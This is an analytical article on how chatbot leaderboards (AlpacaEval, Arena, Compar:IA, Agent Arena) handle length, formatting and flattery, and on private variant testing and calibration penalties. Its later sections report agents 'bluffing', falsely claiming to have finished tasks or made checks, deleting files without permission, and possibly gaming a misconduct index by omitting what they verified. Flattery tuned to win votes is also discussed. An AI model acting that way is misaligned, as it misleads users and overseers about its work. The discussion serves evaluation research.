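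The raw win rate rises with length until about 700 words and then drops. Hu and colleagues explain the drop by arguing that excessively long answers are less desirable, for instance because they are less consistent. That is plausible, but it means desirability depends on length after all, at least for very long answers.

The last row also shows a problem with the regression. The judge preferred the longest answers two times in three, yet their length-controlled win rate is only 36.2%. Almost all of these answers must have been longer than the baseline's, so the regression had to estimate the win rate at equal lengths from pairs whose lengths were very different.

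Hu and colleagues propose an alternative, AdapAlpaca, which matches lengths before the comparison and so needs no regression. It has a separate set of baseline answers for each of the five word ranges and compares every answer with a baseline answer from the same range.

To check both methods, they recruited 25 professionals and researchers with experience of language models, and five of them judged each pair. All the tested answers in this table come from GPT-4 Turbo under three prompts. The "enhanced" prompt asked for richly detailed, relevant and logical answers.

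| Prompt | People, ordinary baseline | Judge, raw | Judge, length-controlled | People, baseline of similar length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concise | 10.8 | 16.0 | 35.2 | 29.6 |
| Detailed | 61.6 | 65.8 | 54.1 | 56.0 |
| Enhanced | 66.7 | 70.2 | 49.4 | 58.9 |

Hu and colleagues find that the length-controlled figures miss the values in the first column by up to 24 points, while the raw win rate misses them by at most 5. They find the same pattern with Llama 3 70B and Qwen1.5 72B, and conclude that correcting for length afterwards is unreliable.

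That comparison is not quite fair, because the people in the first column saw answers of unequal length, while the controlled win rate estimates the result if the lengths were equal. The last column is the better standard, and against it the errors for GPT-4 Turbo are 6, 2 and 10 points.

Even by this standard, the correction sometimes fails badly. People preferred Llama's concise answers to baseline answers of similar length only 7% of the time, and Qwen's 9%. The controlled win rates were far too high, at 26% and 31%. The regression also underrated the answers produced with the enhanced prompt. It rated them equal to GPT-4 Turbo's ordinary answers, but people preferred them 59% of the time when the lengths were similar. Some of the advantage that the correction removed therefore came from better content.

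However, information mass doesn't distinguish true content from false. In the lemon tree example, each of B's false claims adds about as much entropy as a true one, and lowers B's desirability only if the judge recognises it as false.

Hu and colleagues also used matched lengths to study direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a chatbot on pairs of preferred and rejected answers without first fitting a reward model to score answers. DPO tends to make answers longer. For three sizes of TÜLU 2, an open model, it lengthened the average answer by about 80 words and raised the ordinary win rate by 4.7, 6.5 and 8.3 points. Against baseline answers of similar length, the gains were 3.2, 5.1 and 7.0 points. On these figures, between two thirds and five sixths of the improvement was not due to length.

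### Who still uses length control

AlpacaEval is out of date as a ranking of leading chatbots. Its official leaderboard file dates from 27 December 2024 and includes none of the frontier models of 2026, according to *What is AlpacaEval?*, a glossary page from the software vendor Klu.

Researchers still use the benchmark, sometimes in modified form, to measure whether a training method has improved a small model. *Rewarding Better Thinking for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) gives the official win rate with and without length control. *Instruction Quality Matters* (2026) also gives both, but with the smaller GPT-4o-mini as judge. *Divergence based Ranked Preference Alignment for LLMs* (2026) keeps the 805 instructions but replaces the regression with a request that the judge, GPT-4.1 mini, not prefer an answer merely because it is longer. It reports only the raw win rate. Such a request is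 much simpler than a regression, but its effect depends on how well the judge follows it.

The correlation of 0.98 with Chatbot Arena applies to the original judge and baseline. Tsai, Nanda and colleagues (2026) used GPT-4o for both in *Aligning Language Models with General Preferences*, and mention that this is not the default setup. They also warn against reading too much into a high score. On the public leaderboard, a version of Llama 3 8B with extra preference training has a length-controlled win rate of 44.7%, compared with 34.4% for the much larger Llama 3 70B. A "null model" that gives every instruction the same specially crafted reply has reached 86.5%.

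Researchers have applied similar corrections to reward models, where a bias towards length would otherwise pass into the chatbot during training. Huang and colleagues estimate the average reward for answers of each length and subtract it from the scores. This improved 33 reward models by an average of about 3 points on a standard test. *Mitigating Length Bias in RLHF Through a Causal Lens* (Kim, Oh and Lee, 2026) instead retrains the reward model on pairs of answers that have the same content at different lengths or different content at the same length.

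### Arena's AutoEvals

Arena now uses a reward model, trained on millions of its own votes, to rank new models before enough people have voted on them. It launched these AutoEvals on 30 July 2026 (*Product Changelog*, 2026). The company says its reward model for text predicts votes 8–10% more accurately than general-purpose judges such as GPT-5.

To rank a new model, Arena takes real prompts and answers from its site and has the new model answer the same prompts. The reward model scores both answers, and a formula turns the difference between the scores into a probability that the new model's answer wins. Arena counts this probability as a fractional vote. It then combines these votes with the human votes on other models and computes the ranking, all in under an hour. Arena labels the score "AutoEval" until enough people have voted.

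Arena tested the method on models released after April 2026, using a reward model trained only on earlier data. AutoEval's scores had a rank correlation above 0.98 with the scores from human votes. AutoEval picked the better of two models more than 90% of the time when their true scores differed by over 10 points, and every time when they differed by over 15.

It is unclear whether AutoEvals control for style. Arena writes that they follow the "exact same" method as its ordinary rankings, which for text would include style control by default, but it doesn't mention style or length in its description of AutoEvals. It also doesn't describe any attempt to remove preferences for either from the reward model, which is meant to reproduce voters' preferences. The high correlation doesn't help answer the question, because a reward model that had learned voters' preference for length would match their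 votes more closely.

Even if Arena applies style control at the last step, the correction may be too small. Nearly all the votes in the regression come from people, so the length coefficient would mostly reflect how strongly people favour length. Suppose B's length alone gives it a 56% chance of beating an equally good answer when people judge, and a 62% chance when the reward model does. The regression would correct for the 56%, and the new model would keep the rest of the advantage until human votes replaced the automatic ones.

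## Do style-adjusted rankings measure ability better?

Correcting for length and formatting can move a model many places in a ranking. Whether the corrected ranking measures ability better depends on why voters prefer long, well-formatted answers, which the votes don't record.

### Two causal chains

Formatting could win votes by making an answer look more careful than it is. If a company trains its model to use headings and bold type, and voters take them as a sign of quality, the model gets votes that its content alone would not have won. In that case formatting biases the ranking, and subtracting its effect brings the ranking closer to ability.

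Formatting could also win votes because it helps the reader. An able model identifies its most important point and puts it under a heading, so the voter finds it quickly and votes for the more useful answer. In that case, formatting mediates the effect of ability on votes, and subtracting the effect of formatting takes away credit the model deserves. Style adjustment also removes deserved credit under the confounding that LMSYS warned about, where good models write both better content and more headings.

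Suppose answer B about the lemon tree beats answer A in 600 of 1,000 votes. To measure how much B's headings and bold type helped, someone would have to remove them and ask another 1,000 people to vote. If B then won only 500 votes, the formatting caused its lead. If it still won 600, voters preferred it for some other reason, such as its length or content. The original votes are the same in both cases, and collecting a million more like them would only make the estimate of B's 60% share more precise.

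The regression has a separate term for each model, which accounts for lasting differences between models. The formatting coefficients therefore come mainly from differences among answers by the same model. These coefficients could still partly reflect quality, because a model may use more bold type on questions where it has more to say, so that its most heavily formatted answers are also its best.

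The leaderboard then applies these coefficients to the large, systematic differences in style between models. *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that each model keeps a distinctive pattern of Markdown even after a placeholder has replaced all its words. In practice, style control deducts a nearly fixed amount from each model's rating for its habits. In the French votes discussed below, the change in a model's rating correlated at −0.98 with its average amount of formatting. This confirms that the subtraction works as designed, but not whether the models deserved to lose those points.

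Some researchers treat formatting as an ability in its own right. *MDEval* (2025) benchmarks "Markdown Awareness", scoring models on how well they structure their answers, and checks the scores against human preferences. If formatting is a skill, as this benchmark assumes, then style control removes a skill from the rankings.

### Votes from the French arena

Zilinskas and colleagues published their study of Compar:IA as a preprint on 30 September 2026. Zilinskas is affiliated with the arena, and his two co-authors with a Paris university. They started with 137,293 French-language votes that had a clear winner, and used 137,113 of these, covering 116 models, to analyse formatting. For each vote they reconstructed the text the user had seen at that moment, which excludes later messages in the 11% of conversations that continued after the vote.

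They fitted the Bradley-Terry model with five formatting features, then added length and several measures of language, including vocabulary variety. To measure variety, a program takes every run of 50 words in an answer, divides the number of different words in it by 50, and averages the results. Unlike simpler measures, this average hardly depends on the answer's length.

The table gives the change in the odds of winning when an answer exceeds its rival by one standard deviation on a feature:

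| Feature | Alone | With the other formatting features | With length and language too |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bold | +27.0% | +19.0% | +11.0% |
| Headers | +22.3% | +9.1% | +6.8% |
| Lists | +16.8% | +6.6% | +1.7% |
| Emojis | +8.8% | +3.5% | +3.3% |
| Code blocks | +4.8% | +0.8% | +2.4% |
| Length | – | – | +8.3% |
| Vocabulary variety | – | – | +16.8% |

Between two otherwise equal models, 19.0% higher odds mean a 54.3% chance of winning instead of 50%, and 11.0% higher odds mean 52.6%. The last column uses only the 127,092 battles with complete measurements. On that smaller sample, the coefficient for bold type was +20.4% before the researchers added controls for length and language, so the change in sample does not explain its fall.

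Most of the estimates shrink as the regression includes more features, because the features overlap, as they did in LMSYS's data. Even the length estimate is hard to interpret, because the full model also includes a second vocabulary measure that automatically falls as answers get longer.

The associations with bold type and vocabulary variety were the most robust. The association with variety remained when the researchers left out function words such as "the" and "of" (+11.7%), and when they left out capitalised words as a rough way of excluding names (+13.3%). It is doubtful that variety counts as style, because an answer may use a wider range of words when it is more specific. Adjusting for variety would then penalise the extra detail.

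Formatting mattered less in longer conversations. In the regression with formatting alone, bold type raised the odds by 30.1% when users voted after a single question, and by 7.4% when they had asked several. When the regression also included length and language, the figures were 15.8% and 3.1%, while the effect of vocabulary variety fell only from 16.2% to 13.7%. Voters may rely on formatting when they know little else about the two models, and less once they have seen how each handles a correction. But users decide whether to continue, so the two groups may differ in other ways. Also, only about 11% of the battles had more than one question.

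The results also vary by task, which gives some support to the view that formatting helps. Code blocks were associated with 13.1% higher odds in requests for code and 6.1% lower odds in writing tasks. Bold type showed a clear advantage in explanations, summaries and advice, but none in translations, where it has no obvious use. If voters simply liked decoration, one would expect them to like it in every task. The evidence is weak, however, because the researchers sorted the prompts with unvalidated keyword rules, which put about a third of them in the category "other".

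### Why the coefficients don't match Arena's

In LMSYS's August 2024 regression, bold type had a coefficient of 0.019, or about 1.9% higher odds. The French figure with length included is 11.0%, but this doesn't mean that French voters care nearly six times as much about bold type.

Arena's regression uses the relative difference between the two answers, while the French regression by Zilinskas and colleagues uses the plain difference, as Scale AI does for length. A standard deviation therefore does not represent the same kind of gap in both regressions. The French one also includes vocabulary and sentence structure, which Arena leaves out, and covers newer models and users who write in another language.

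### How far the rankings move

Adjusting for formatting alone barely changed the French ratings overall, with a correlation of 0.985 between the raw and adjusted ratings. As on Arena, though, small rating changes moved some closely rated models many places in the ranking. Mistral Large fell from 3rd to 24th, Mistral Small fell from 9th to 33rd, and GPT-5.3 rose from 45th to 27th.

The full adjustment had a larger effect. The correlation with the raw ratings fell to 0.931, and 36 of the 116 models moved by at least ten places. OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b, which uses formatting heavily, dropped 48 places, while GPT-5.3 gained 43 and a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet gained 34. But the added features barely improved predictions of individual votes. The full regression predicted the winner in 64.2% of battles, compared with 63.5% for the regression with formatting alone.

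Compar:IA's public leaderboard, which applies style control by default, showed even larger shifts on 27 July 2026. The control moved GPT-5.3 from 47th to 1st and Mistral Medium from 2nd to 28th. Many people would find the controlled order more believable, but only because they already have an opinion about which model is better.

Other changes on the same leaderboard look less plausible. Gemini 3.1 Pro scores far higher than the older Gemini 2.5 Flash on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks (154.9 against 140.3). Yet French voters ranked Gemini 3.1 Pro 15th and Gemini 2.5 Flash 5th. Style control widened the gap from ten places to fifteen, moving them to 27th and 12th.

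Votes from doctors and other clinicians show a similar pattern on a small scale. In *MedArena*, Wu, Wu and colleagues (2026) collected 1,571 votes on 12 models from 357 users of an arena for medical professionals. They added length, headers, lists, bold type and the presence of citations to the regression. Raw and adjusted ratings had a correlation of 0.96, and the researchers conclude that style does not significantly affect the ranking. But the adjustment moved Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking from first to third and put Gemini 2.5 Pro first. The high correlation shows only that the adjustment changed little overall. Both sets of ratings could be wrong in the same way if voters rewarded something other than ability.

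In this regression, bold type and lists had significant coefficients and length did not, whereas LMSYS found that length mattered most. Yet the preferred answers were longer, with a median of 4,386 characters against 3,804. Wu and colleagues infer that length itself contributes little to perceived quality. But the coefficients for lists and bold type may also include part of length's effect, as happens with overlapping features in the French data.

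The clinicians' own explanations make it even harder to separate style from substance. Only 153 votes came with a reason. About a third of the reasons concerned depth and detail, and about a fifth concerned accuracy. One clinician wrote that a model "breaks down the causes better". An answer that does this well will often contain a list, so it is hard to say how much the list itself influenced the vote.

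### Comparison with capability benchmarks

If style control removes bias, the adjusted ranking should agree better with tests that don't depend on voters' preferences. Zilinskas and colleagues checked this on seven capability benchmarks. For each benchmark, they calculated the rank correlation for the models that appeared in both rankings. The correlation is 1 when the two orders match and 0 when they are unrelated.

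| Benchmark | Models in common | Raw ranking | Formatting controlled | Everything controlled | Change from formatting control (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch Capabilities Index | 38 | 0.717 | 0.703 | 0.635 | −0.079 to +0.054 |
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 32 | 0.753 | 0.741 | 0.664 | −0.063 to +0.035 |
| LiveBench (mixed tasks) | 17 | 0.419 | 0.277 | 0.358 | −0.485 to +0.097 |
| FrontierMath (mathematics) | 13 | 0.699 | 0.655 | 0.534 | −0.223 to 0.000 |
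| SciCode (scientific programming) | 12 | 0.413 | 0.399 | 0.336 | −0.149 to +0.073 |
| ARC-AGI-2 (puzzles) | 10 | 0.537 | 0.488 | 0.303 | −0.367 to +0.209 |
| Aider Polyglot (programming) | 10 | 0.382 | 0.345 | 0.539 | −0.314 to +0.199 |

Formatting control lowered the correlation with all seven benchmarks, but the interval for each change includes zero, so none of the falls is statistically reliable. Seven falls out of seven are also weaker evidence than they would be if the tests were independent, because all seven use the same two arena rankings, many of the same models appear in several rows, and a model that is good at one benchmark is usually good at others.

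The result does count against large claims for style control. On the Epoch index, which shares the most models with the rankings, the interval makes an improvement of more than about 0.05 unlikely. The full adjustment did worse than formatting control on that index, lowering the correlation by 0.081 (interval −0.199 to +0.005), and it lowered the correlation on six of the seven benchmarks. This would be expected if length and varied vocabulary partly reflect ability, though again every interval includes zero.

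The overlap is small because the researchers matched only identical versions of a model. At most 38 of the 116 models qualified, and only ten did on some benchmarks, so one or two unusual models can change the result. GPT-5.3 and Mistral Medium, which moved so far on the public leaderboard, are both missing from the comparison with the Epoch index, which means the index can't show whether style control made their rankings more accurate.

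Even if style adjustment reliably lowered the correlation with benchmarks, that would not prove that formatting is a sign of quality, because newer models tend both to be more capable and to format more. *Estimating Consumer Preferences for LLMs* (Caoui, 2025) found that the average answer on LMArena had 6 bold passages and 563 tokens in the summer of 2024, and 18 bold passages and 995 tokens in the spring and summer of 2025. If the French arena has the same trend, a ranking that rewards formatting partly sorts models by age, which improves its agreement with benchmarks. Adjusting for formatting could then lower the correlation even if formatting were purely a source of bias.

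Benchmarks are also an imperfect standard for judging rankings. They mostly test science, mathematics and programming, whereas visitors to an arena often want an explanation or help with a letter. In Caoui's data, models with higher scores on programming benchmarks did better with voters on coding and mathematics but tended to do slightly worse on writing and casual conversation. A ranking could therefore become a better guide to everyday usefulness while agreeing less with a programming test.

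Zilinskas and colleagues also compared their results with LMArena's rankings. Controlling for formatting raised the correlation by between 0.008 and 0.072 in the four versions they tried, but all four intervals included zero. The full adjustment lowered the correlation in all four. As with AlpacaEval's agreement with Arena, a closer match could simply mean that the same cues raise scores in both rankings.

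The researchers advise arenas to publish the raw and adjusted rankings side by side. The gap between a model's two ranks shows how much its rank depends on presentation, without implying that either one is correct. They also want arenas to say plainly that controlling for length and Markdown may remove part of what makes an answer complete. This advice seems right on this evidence, and it is notable because one of the researchers is at an arena that shows the adjusted ranking by default.

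### How much of the improvement is intelligence?

Caoui, an economist at the University of Toronto, estimates that chatbots became 38% more valuable to the average user between July 2024 and July 2025, and attributes 61% of this gain to greater model intelligence. If that is right, voters mostly reward substance. But the 61% figure depends heavily on how he separates intelligence from style.

Caoui's model adds up two kinds of value. The first comes from the answer's length, formatting, readability, tone and degree of caution. The second comes from the language model that wrote the answer, and Caoui explains it by that model's benchmark scores, whether it reasons before answering, and how much text it can take in at once. He assumes that correctness and relevance depend on the language model's capabilities, and does not check whether any answer is correct.

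Caoui first uses the votes to estimate how much users value each style feature and how strong each model is apart from style. He then compares these strengths with benchmark results. An increase of 10 points on a 100-point intelligence index was associated with a 0.341 increase in the log-odds of winning, or about a 58% chance of beating an otherwise equal model. Style-adjusted strength therefore rises with measured ability. But Caoui doesn't report the same comparison for unadjusted strength, so his result can't show that the adjustment helped.

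For the 61%, he calculates the value of the models available in each year to users who choose the best one for every prompt. The scale has no natural unit:

| Models and style | Value to the average user |
|---|---|
| July 2024 | 4.60 |
| July 2025, with answer style set to the 2024 average | 5.66 |
| July 2025, as it was | 6.35 |

The total gain is 1.75, of which 1.06 (61%) remains when the 2025 models write in the average style of 2024. This share is 71% for programming and 56% for practical guidance. If users have to stay with one company for all their prompts, the overall share is 58%.

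The 1.06 reflects an increase in the number of models as well as improvement in their quality. Caoui lists 11 models for July 2024 and 22 for July 2025. His formula takes the logarithm of a sum over all available models, so doubling the list adds the logarithm of 2, or 0.69, even if the new models are on average no better than the old ones. That would leave only about 0.37 for improvement in the models themselves, roughly a fifth of the total gain. This calculation is rough, but Caoui also notes that the share includes the entry of new models.

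By contrast, counting length as part of intelligence would raise the share above 61%. Caoui classes it as style, although he writes that longer answers are probably also more complete and accurate. He says he tested the alternative in an appendix, but the appendix is blank in the draft of 26 December 2025. The strength of each model also includes anything else voters consistently liked about it that he did not measure, such as a sense of humour. We therefore can't tell from the 61% how much of a model's success is due to style.

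### Experiments with the content held fixed

No arena appears to have published a randomised trial of formatting. The closest substitute is a small study in *Judging the Judges* (Soumik, 2026), which mainly tests LLM judges.

Soumik had Gemini 2.5 Flash write answers to 50 questions, each once in Markdown and once in plain prose with the same content. Five judges compared the two versions in both orders and could declare a tie, which Soumik regards as the correct verdict. He subtracted the share of verdicts for prose from the share for Markdown, so that 0 means no preference and 1 means that Markdown always won:

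| Judge | Preference for Markdown |
|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.76 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.72 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.68 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.40 |
| GPT-4o | 0.10 |

Four of the five judge models clearly preferred Markdown. These models are no longer current, and the two versions may have differed slightly in wording because a language model wrote both. The preference was generally strongest for mathematics, programming and factual questions, and weakest for creative writing. Soumik suggests that judges may be responding to a real gain in readability on technical questions.

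Elsewhere in the paper, Soumik rejects that explanation based on a test with people. He and another annotator each read 30 of the pairs and chose the version they would rather use. They picked Markdown in 57% of their 60 verdicts, while four of the judges picked it 73% to 97% of the time on the same pairs. He concludes that the judges are biased.

Two people are too few to support that conclusion. Even if the 60 verdicts were independent, the true rate could lie anywhere between about 44% and 69%, a range that includes both no preference and a strong one. The annotators agreed with each other on only 53% of the pairs, barely more than chance. Soumik concludes that the choice is ambiguous, but the two may have had different tastes. Caoui's estimates suggest that tastes do vary a great deal, with about 56% of users liking more bold type and 44% liking less.

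A larger trial would show whether formatting changes votes, and by how much, but not whether voters were right to be influenced. Zilinskas and colleagues cite a 2018 meta-analysis by Schneider and colleagues, which covers 103 studies and 12,201 participants. It found that headings, emphasis and similar signals helped people remember and apply what they had learned. Those participants were studying teaching materials that were presumably correct, whereas a chatbot's answer may be wrong even if it has clear headings.

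To tell whether headings help readers or merely persuade them, researchers would have to test what readers believe after reading an answer, as well as which answer they choose. They could show B with headings to half the readers and without headings to the other half, then ask everyone what the owner of the lemon tree should do first and which of the ten claims they doubt. If the headings helped readers find the right step and left them just as likely to doubt the three false claims, subtracting the effect of headings would make the ranking worse. If the headings made readers less likely to doubt the false claims, at least part of the subtraction would be justified.

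## Can a model still be tuned to please voters?

Style control uses a regression to adjust only for features that a program measures, such as length and Markdown, so a developer gains little from adding more of either. It doesn't adjust for warmth, flattery, humour or word choice, and a developer who wants a higher rank can train for those instead.

Suppose the developer of A's model trains it to open every answer with a compliment, such as "Well done for spotting this so early", and this raises the model's chance of beating an equally good model from 50% to 55%, a gain of about 35 rating points. The compliment adds perhaps 15 tokens to A's 300. With LMSYS's August 2024 length coefficient and a standard deviation of 0.5, style control removes about 2 points. The other 33 still count towards the model's strength because the regression has no term for compliments.

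Arena could add a term for flattery, but only after someone noticed the habit and found a way to measure it, and by then developers might have moved on to another. Some features that please voters are also hard to call bias, such as a joke when the user asked for one.

A model can still gain votes through a feature that the style control measures, because each coefficient is an average over all models. If voters like one model's extra length more than they like other models' extra length, perhaps because it consists of examples, the control doesn't remove the above-average part of the benefit. Automatic benchmarks with length control have a similar weakness, since outputs without useful content can score well on them, as the null model's did on AlpacaEval.

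Tuning on votes works, at least for images. In October 2026 Arena described a training method that combines 5 million of its votes with rewards based on explicit criteria. The method took an open image model, FLUX.2-dev, to second place on Arena's text-to-image leaderboard, though much of that rise may be due to better pictures.

### Llama 4 Maverick

The best-known case in text is Meta's Llama 4 Maverick. When Meta launched the model in April 2025, it advertised an arena score of 1417, which ranked second. A note in the announcement disclosed that the score came from an experimental chat version that Meta had optimised for conversation. That version wrote long, chatty answers with many emojis, while the version available for download wrote shorter, plainer ones.

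Within days, LMArena published more than 2,000 of the experimental model's battles, said that Meta should have made it clearer that the model was customised for human preference, and promised to update its rules. It also added the downloadable version to the leaderboard, where it ranked 32nd. Meta said that it experiments with all kinds of custom variants, and denied having trained its models on test sets.

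Style control lowered the experimental version only from second to fifth. That version also lost places when Chen and colleagues added emojis and tone to the regression. The downloadable version was still far below, in 32nd place. Some of that gap may reflect better answers, since training on preferences can improve content as well as style. The comparison is also between a style-adjusted rank and an unadjusted one. But one would expect a large gap if Meta had tuned the experimental version for more than length and Markdown.

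### Private testing

Meta had also tested many other versions. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) analysed about 2 million battles and 243 models from January 2024 to April 2025. More than half of these researchers worked at Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard. They found 27 private variants from Meta in the run-up to Llama 4, or 43 including the separate leaderboard for questions about images. They also found 10 from Google between January and March 2025, and none from academic labs.

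In private testing, a developer enters several anonymous variants and publishes only the one with the highest score. Part of the resulting gain is luck, because each score is based on a limited number of votes, and the highest of several such scores is usually an overestimate even if all the variants are equally good. The rest of the gain exists because voters really do prefer the chosen variant, and it would remain with more votes.

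The two sides disagree about the size of the gain. In one passage, Singh and colleagues report a simulated gain of about 100 points from testing 10 variants. In another, they report about 50 points from 20 variants. The two figures can't both describe the same simulation, because testing more variants can only raise the expected top score. Arena replied that the result depends on how widely the simulated scores vary, which the researchers had chosen arbitrarily.

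That objection is sound. If scores follow a bell curve, the best of 10 is on average about 1.5 standard deviations above the mean, and the best of 20 about 1.9. The two reported gains therefore imply standard deviations of about 65 and 27 points, and we can't learn from either how much real variants differ.

Arena estimates a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, falling to zero as new votes come in. A rough calculation gives a similar figure for luck alone. If each variant has 3,000 votes against evenly matched opponents, its score has a standard error of about 6 points, so the best of 50 identical variants would score about 14 points too high.

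So Arena's estimate probably leaves out real differences between variants. Arena considers those differences legitimate. It argues that any larger gain has to come from "substantial model improvements" and that a good benchmark should help developers find their best model. But voters may prefer a variant because it flatters them. If one of Meta's 27 variants had won for that reason, Meta would have found it through private testing, and new votes would have confirmed its lead.

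Singh and colleagues also ran a small test on the arena itself. They entered the same 8-billion-parameter model twice under different names, and the two entries scored 1069 and 1052, with four other models between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1097 and 1059, with nine models between them. Arena points out that the confidence intervals for the identical pair overlap, and those for the other pair do too. The test shows that chance can move a model several places, but it can't establish how much a developer gains by choosing among versions that really differ.

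### Unequal access to data

Every battle also gives developers information about what users ask. A developer that serves its own model sees every prompt sent to the model, while one whose model runs on someone else's servers may get only a fifth of them. Singh and colleagues estimate that OpenAI received 20.4% of all arena data and Google 19.2%, together about as much as all open models.

Arena objects that Singh and colleagues put the share of open-source models at 8.8%, when its own statistics gave open models 40.9%. The figures differ mainly because the smaller one covers only fully open-source models and leaves out those, such as Llama, that anyone can download but that are not fully open source. Singh and colleagues count these separately, at 29.7%. Adding their figure of 8.9% for fully open-source models gives 38.6%, close to Arena's number.

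Past prompts help a developer to prepare for future ones. Of the prompts that Cohere's models received in December 2024, 7.3% came back word for word in January. To estimate what such data is worth, Singh and colleagues trained a small model three times, with different shares of arena data. They tested it on ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult arena prompts, with GPT-4o as the judge, and on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge:

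| Share of arena data in training | Win rate on ArenaHard against Llama 3.1 8B | MMLU score |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The win rate rose by 112% in relative terms, but knowledge did not improve. Arena correctly replies that no human voted in this experiment, so it can't show a 112% gain on the arena. Singh and colleagues note that ArenaHard's rankings correlate at 98.6% with the arena's, but that correlation across ordinary models may not hold for one trained on the same kind of prompts. The experiment also doesn't show whether the model learned to write better answers or only answers that GPT-4o rates highly. MMLU scores can't tell us which, because MMLU tests knowledge, and the arena data may have taught the model to explain things more clearly.

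### What changed afterwards

Arena denies that its testing policy was secret or favoured large companies. It says it published the rules in March 2024, that any developer may test as many variants as its capacity allows, and that it had evaluated nine unreleased models for Cohere since January 2025. But it also promised to state explicitly that all developers may test several variants, which suggests the published rules had not made this clear.

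Singh and colleagues asked Arena to publish every score, including those of private variants, and to limit each developer to about three variants at a time. Arena accepted neither proposal in its reply. If a developer had tested more than ten variants in parallel, Arena planned to mark the released model's score as "provisional" until it had 2,000 new votes. This helps correct a score inflated by luck, but it doesn't remove the advantage of a variant that pleases voters. Singh and colleagues also counted 205 models that had almost stopped appearing in battles, compared with 47 officially listed as retired. Arena then promised to say which models it had retired, and its changelog now refers readers to a public record of retirements.

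The company has since built a business on the same kind of feedback. In a funding announcement, LMArena (2026) said that it earns revenue by selling evaluations to AI labs and other businesses. It named OpenAI, Google and xAI among those that use its evaluations to improve their models for "user preferences". Tuning for voters is therefore part of what the company sells, though this doesn't show that paying customers get better ranks.

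### From votes to observed behaviour

On 4 June 2026 Arena launched Agent Arena, a leaderboard for agents (language models that carry out tasks with tools such as web search or a command line). Arena assigns a model to each session at random and records signals of how the session goes, without having anyone compare two answers. A model's score on each signal is the average outcome of its sessions minus the average for an even mix of all models. Because assignment is random, a model can get easier tasks or more generous users only by chance.

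It doesn't guarantee that the outcomes measure good work. At launch there were five:

| Signal | What counts in the agent's favour | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Confirmed success | The user clicks "approve" | User's reaction |
| Praise vs. complaint | Praise outnumbers complaints in the user's messages | User's reaction |
| Steerability | The user accepts a fix after correcting the agent | User's reaction |
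| Bash recovery | The agent recovers quickly after a failed command | Record of commands |
| Tool hallucination | The agent doesn't call a tool that does not exist | Record of tool calls |

An agent can still do well on the signals based on users' reactions by being pleasant or sounding sure. Arena describes what it calls "bluffing", in which an agent leaves part of a job undone and presents the result as complete. If the user doesn't notice, she may approve and praise the work, which would be recorded as a success on both signals. Users have a better chance of noticing than voters in a chat arena, because a broken program eventually fails to run.

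Arena has since revised some of the signals. Steerability originally measured only what happened after a correction, so an agent that made more mistakes had more chances to pass. Since 30 September it has covered every turn that Arena can judge. Bash recovery became "Bash Reliability" on 12 October and now measures failures per command. Arena also replaced the fixed rules it used to identify failures with an LLM judge, because the rules sometimes flagged correct tests and missed hidden errors.

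A model's rank can depend on which signals are counted. On 22 November 2026, Arena's *Coding Index* (2026) put Claude Fable 5.2 first with 1,487 points, 107 ahead of Claude Opus 5.5. On task completion alone, Fable led Opus by only 4 points and trailed Claude Sonnet 5.5. Most of its overall lead must therefore come from the other signals, which are praise, steerability and command-line reliability. Fable may make fewer command-line errors, or its users may like working with it more.

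### The Alignment Index

The Alignment Index, launched on 8 October 2026, measures misconduct, which UA.News' *Arena raises $200 million at a $3.1 billion valuation* lists as unauthorised actions, false attribution (crediting information to the wrong source) and deceptive completion (falsely claiming to have finished a task). According to Arena, the index compares 27 models across 90,000 agent sessions, and even the best sometimes delete files without permission or claim to have made checks they never did.

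False attribution and deceptive completion are ways to produce persuasive cues with little effort. Suppose the owner of the lemon tree asks an agent to write a care guide and check it against three gardening sites. The agent opens one site, then writes "checked against three sources". That claim would probably help the agent win votes, but it should count against the agent in the Alignment Index, because the session record shows only one visit. If the agent had opened all three sites but misunderstood them, the guide could contain B's three false claims even though the agent described its work honestly.

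Someone or something still has to compare what the agent wrote with what it did. Reading 90,000 sessions by hand would be a huge job, so a language model presumably does much of it. Arena itself reported in September 2026 that LLM judges prefer their own answers 70% more often than people do. If the judge in an index like this came from one of the ranked companies, it might score that company's agents more leniently.

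The size of this bias is uncertain. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) argues that judges often wrongly choose their own answer because the question is too hard for them, and that they make similar mistakes with other models' answers. In a test on 37,448 queries, only 51% of the initial findings of self-preference remained statistically significant after correcting for this. Self-preference is also less of a worry when the judge can check a log of the pages the agent opened than when it has to decide which of two essays is better.

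Rare failures may be a greater difficulty. *Pressure Reveals Character* (2026) tested 24 models in 904 invented scenarios, using an AI judge that its researchers compared with human judges. The accompanying leaderboard, *Behavioural AI Safety Evaluations*, reports a correlation of 0.84 between the judge's scores and human scores, but an F1 score of only 0.33 on the criteria for failure. F1 combines the share of real failures that a judge finds with the share of the failures it flags that are real, so a judge that managed a third on both would score 0.33. A judge can therefore agree with people about how good models are overall and still be poor at identifying the particular sessions in which an agent lied. Arena's judge may do better because tool records give it firmer evidence, but the Alignment Index depends on detecting these individual failures.

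Developers could also train agents against such an index. An agent can lower its rate of deceptive completion by finishing its work or by admitting what it left undone, and either would be an improvement. But it could also lower the rate by no longer saying what it had checked. The owner of the lemon tree would then receive a confident care guide with no statement about sources, and the index would count no false claim.

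## How does a calibration penalty make false confidence costly?

A calibration penalty lowers a model's score when the model claims 95% confidence in a diagnosis that has only a 60% chance of being right. A model is well calibrated if its stated confidence matches how often it is right, so about 60% of the answers it gives with 60% confidence are right. Developers can add the penalty to a model's training reward, and benchmark makers can add it to their scoring.

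### Why right-or-wrong scoring favours guessing

Many models learn to reason by answering questions with known answers. A program compares the final answer with the key and gives a reward of 1 if it is correct and 0 if it is not. "I don't know" also earns 0, so a guess with a 1% chance of being right has a higher expected reward than admitting ignorance. The reward doesn't depend on stated confidence either, so B's diagnosis would earn 0.6 on average whether the model claimed 95% or 60%.

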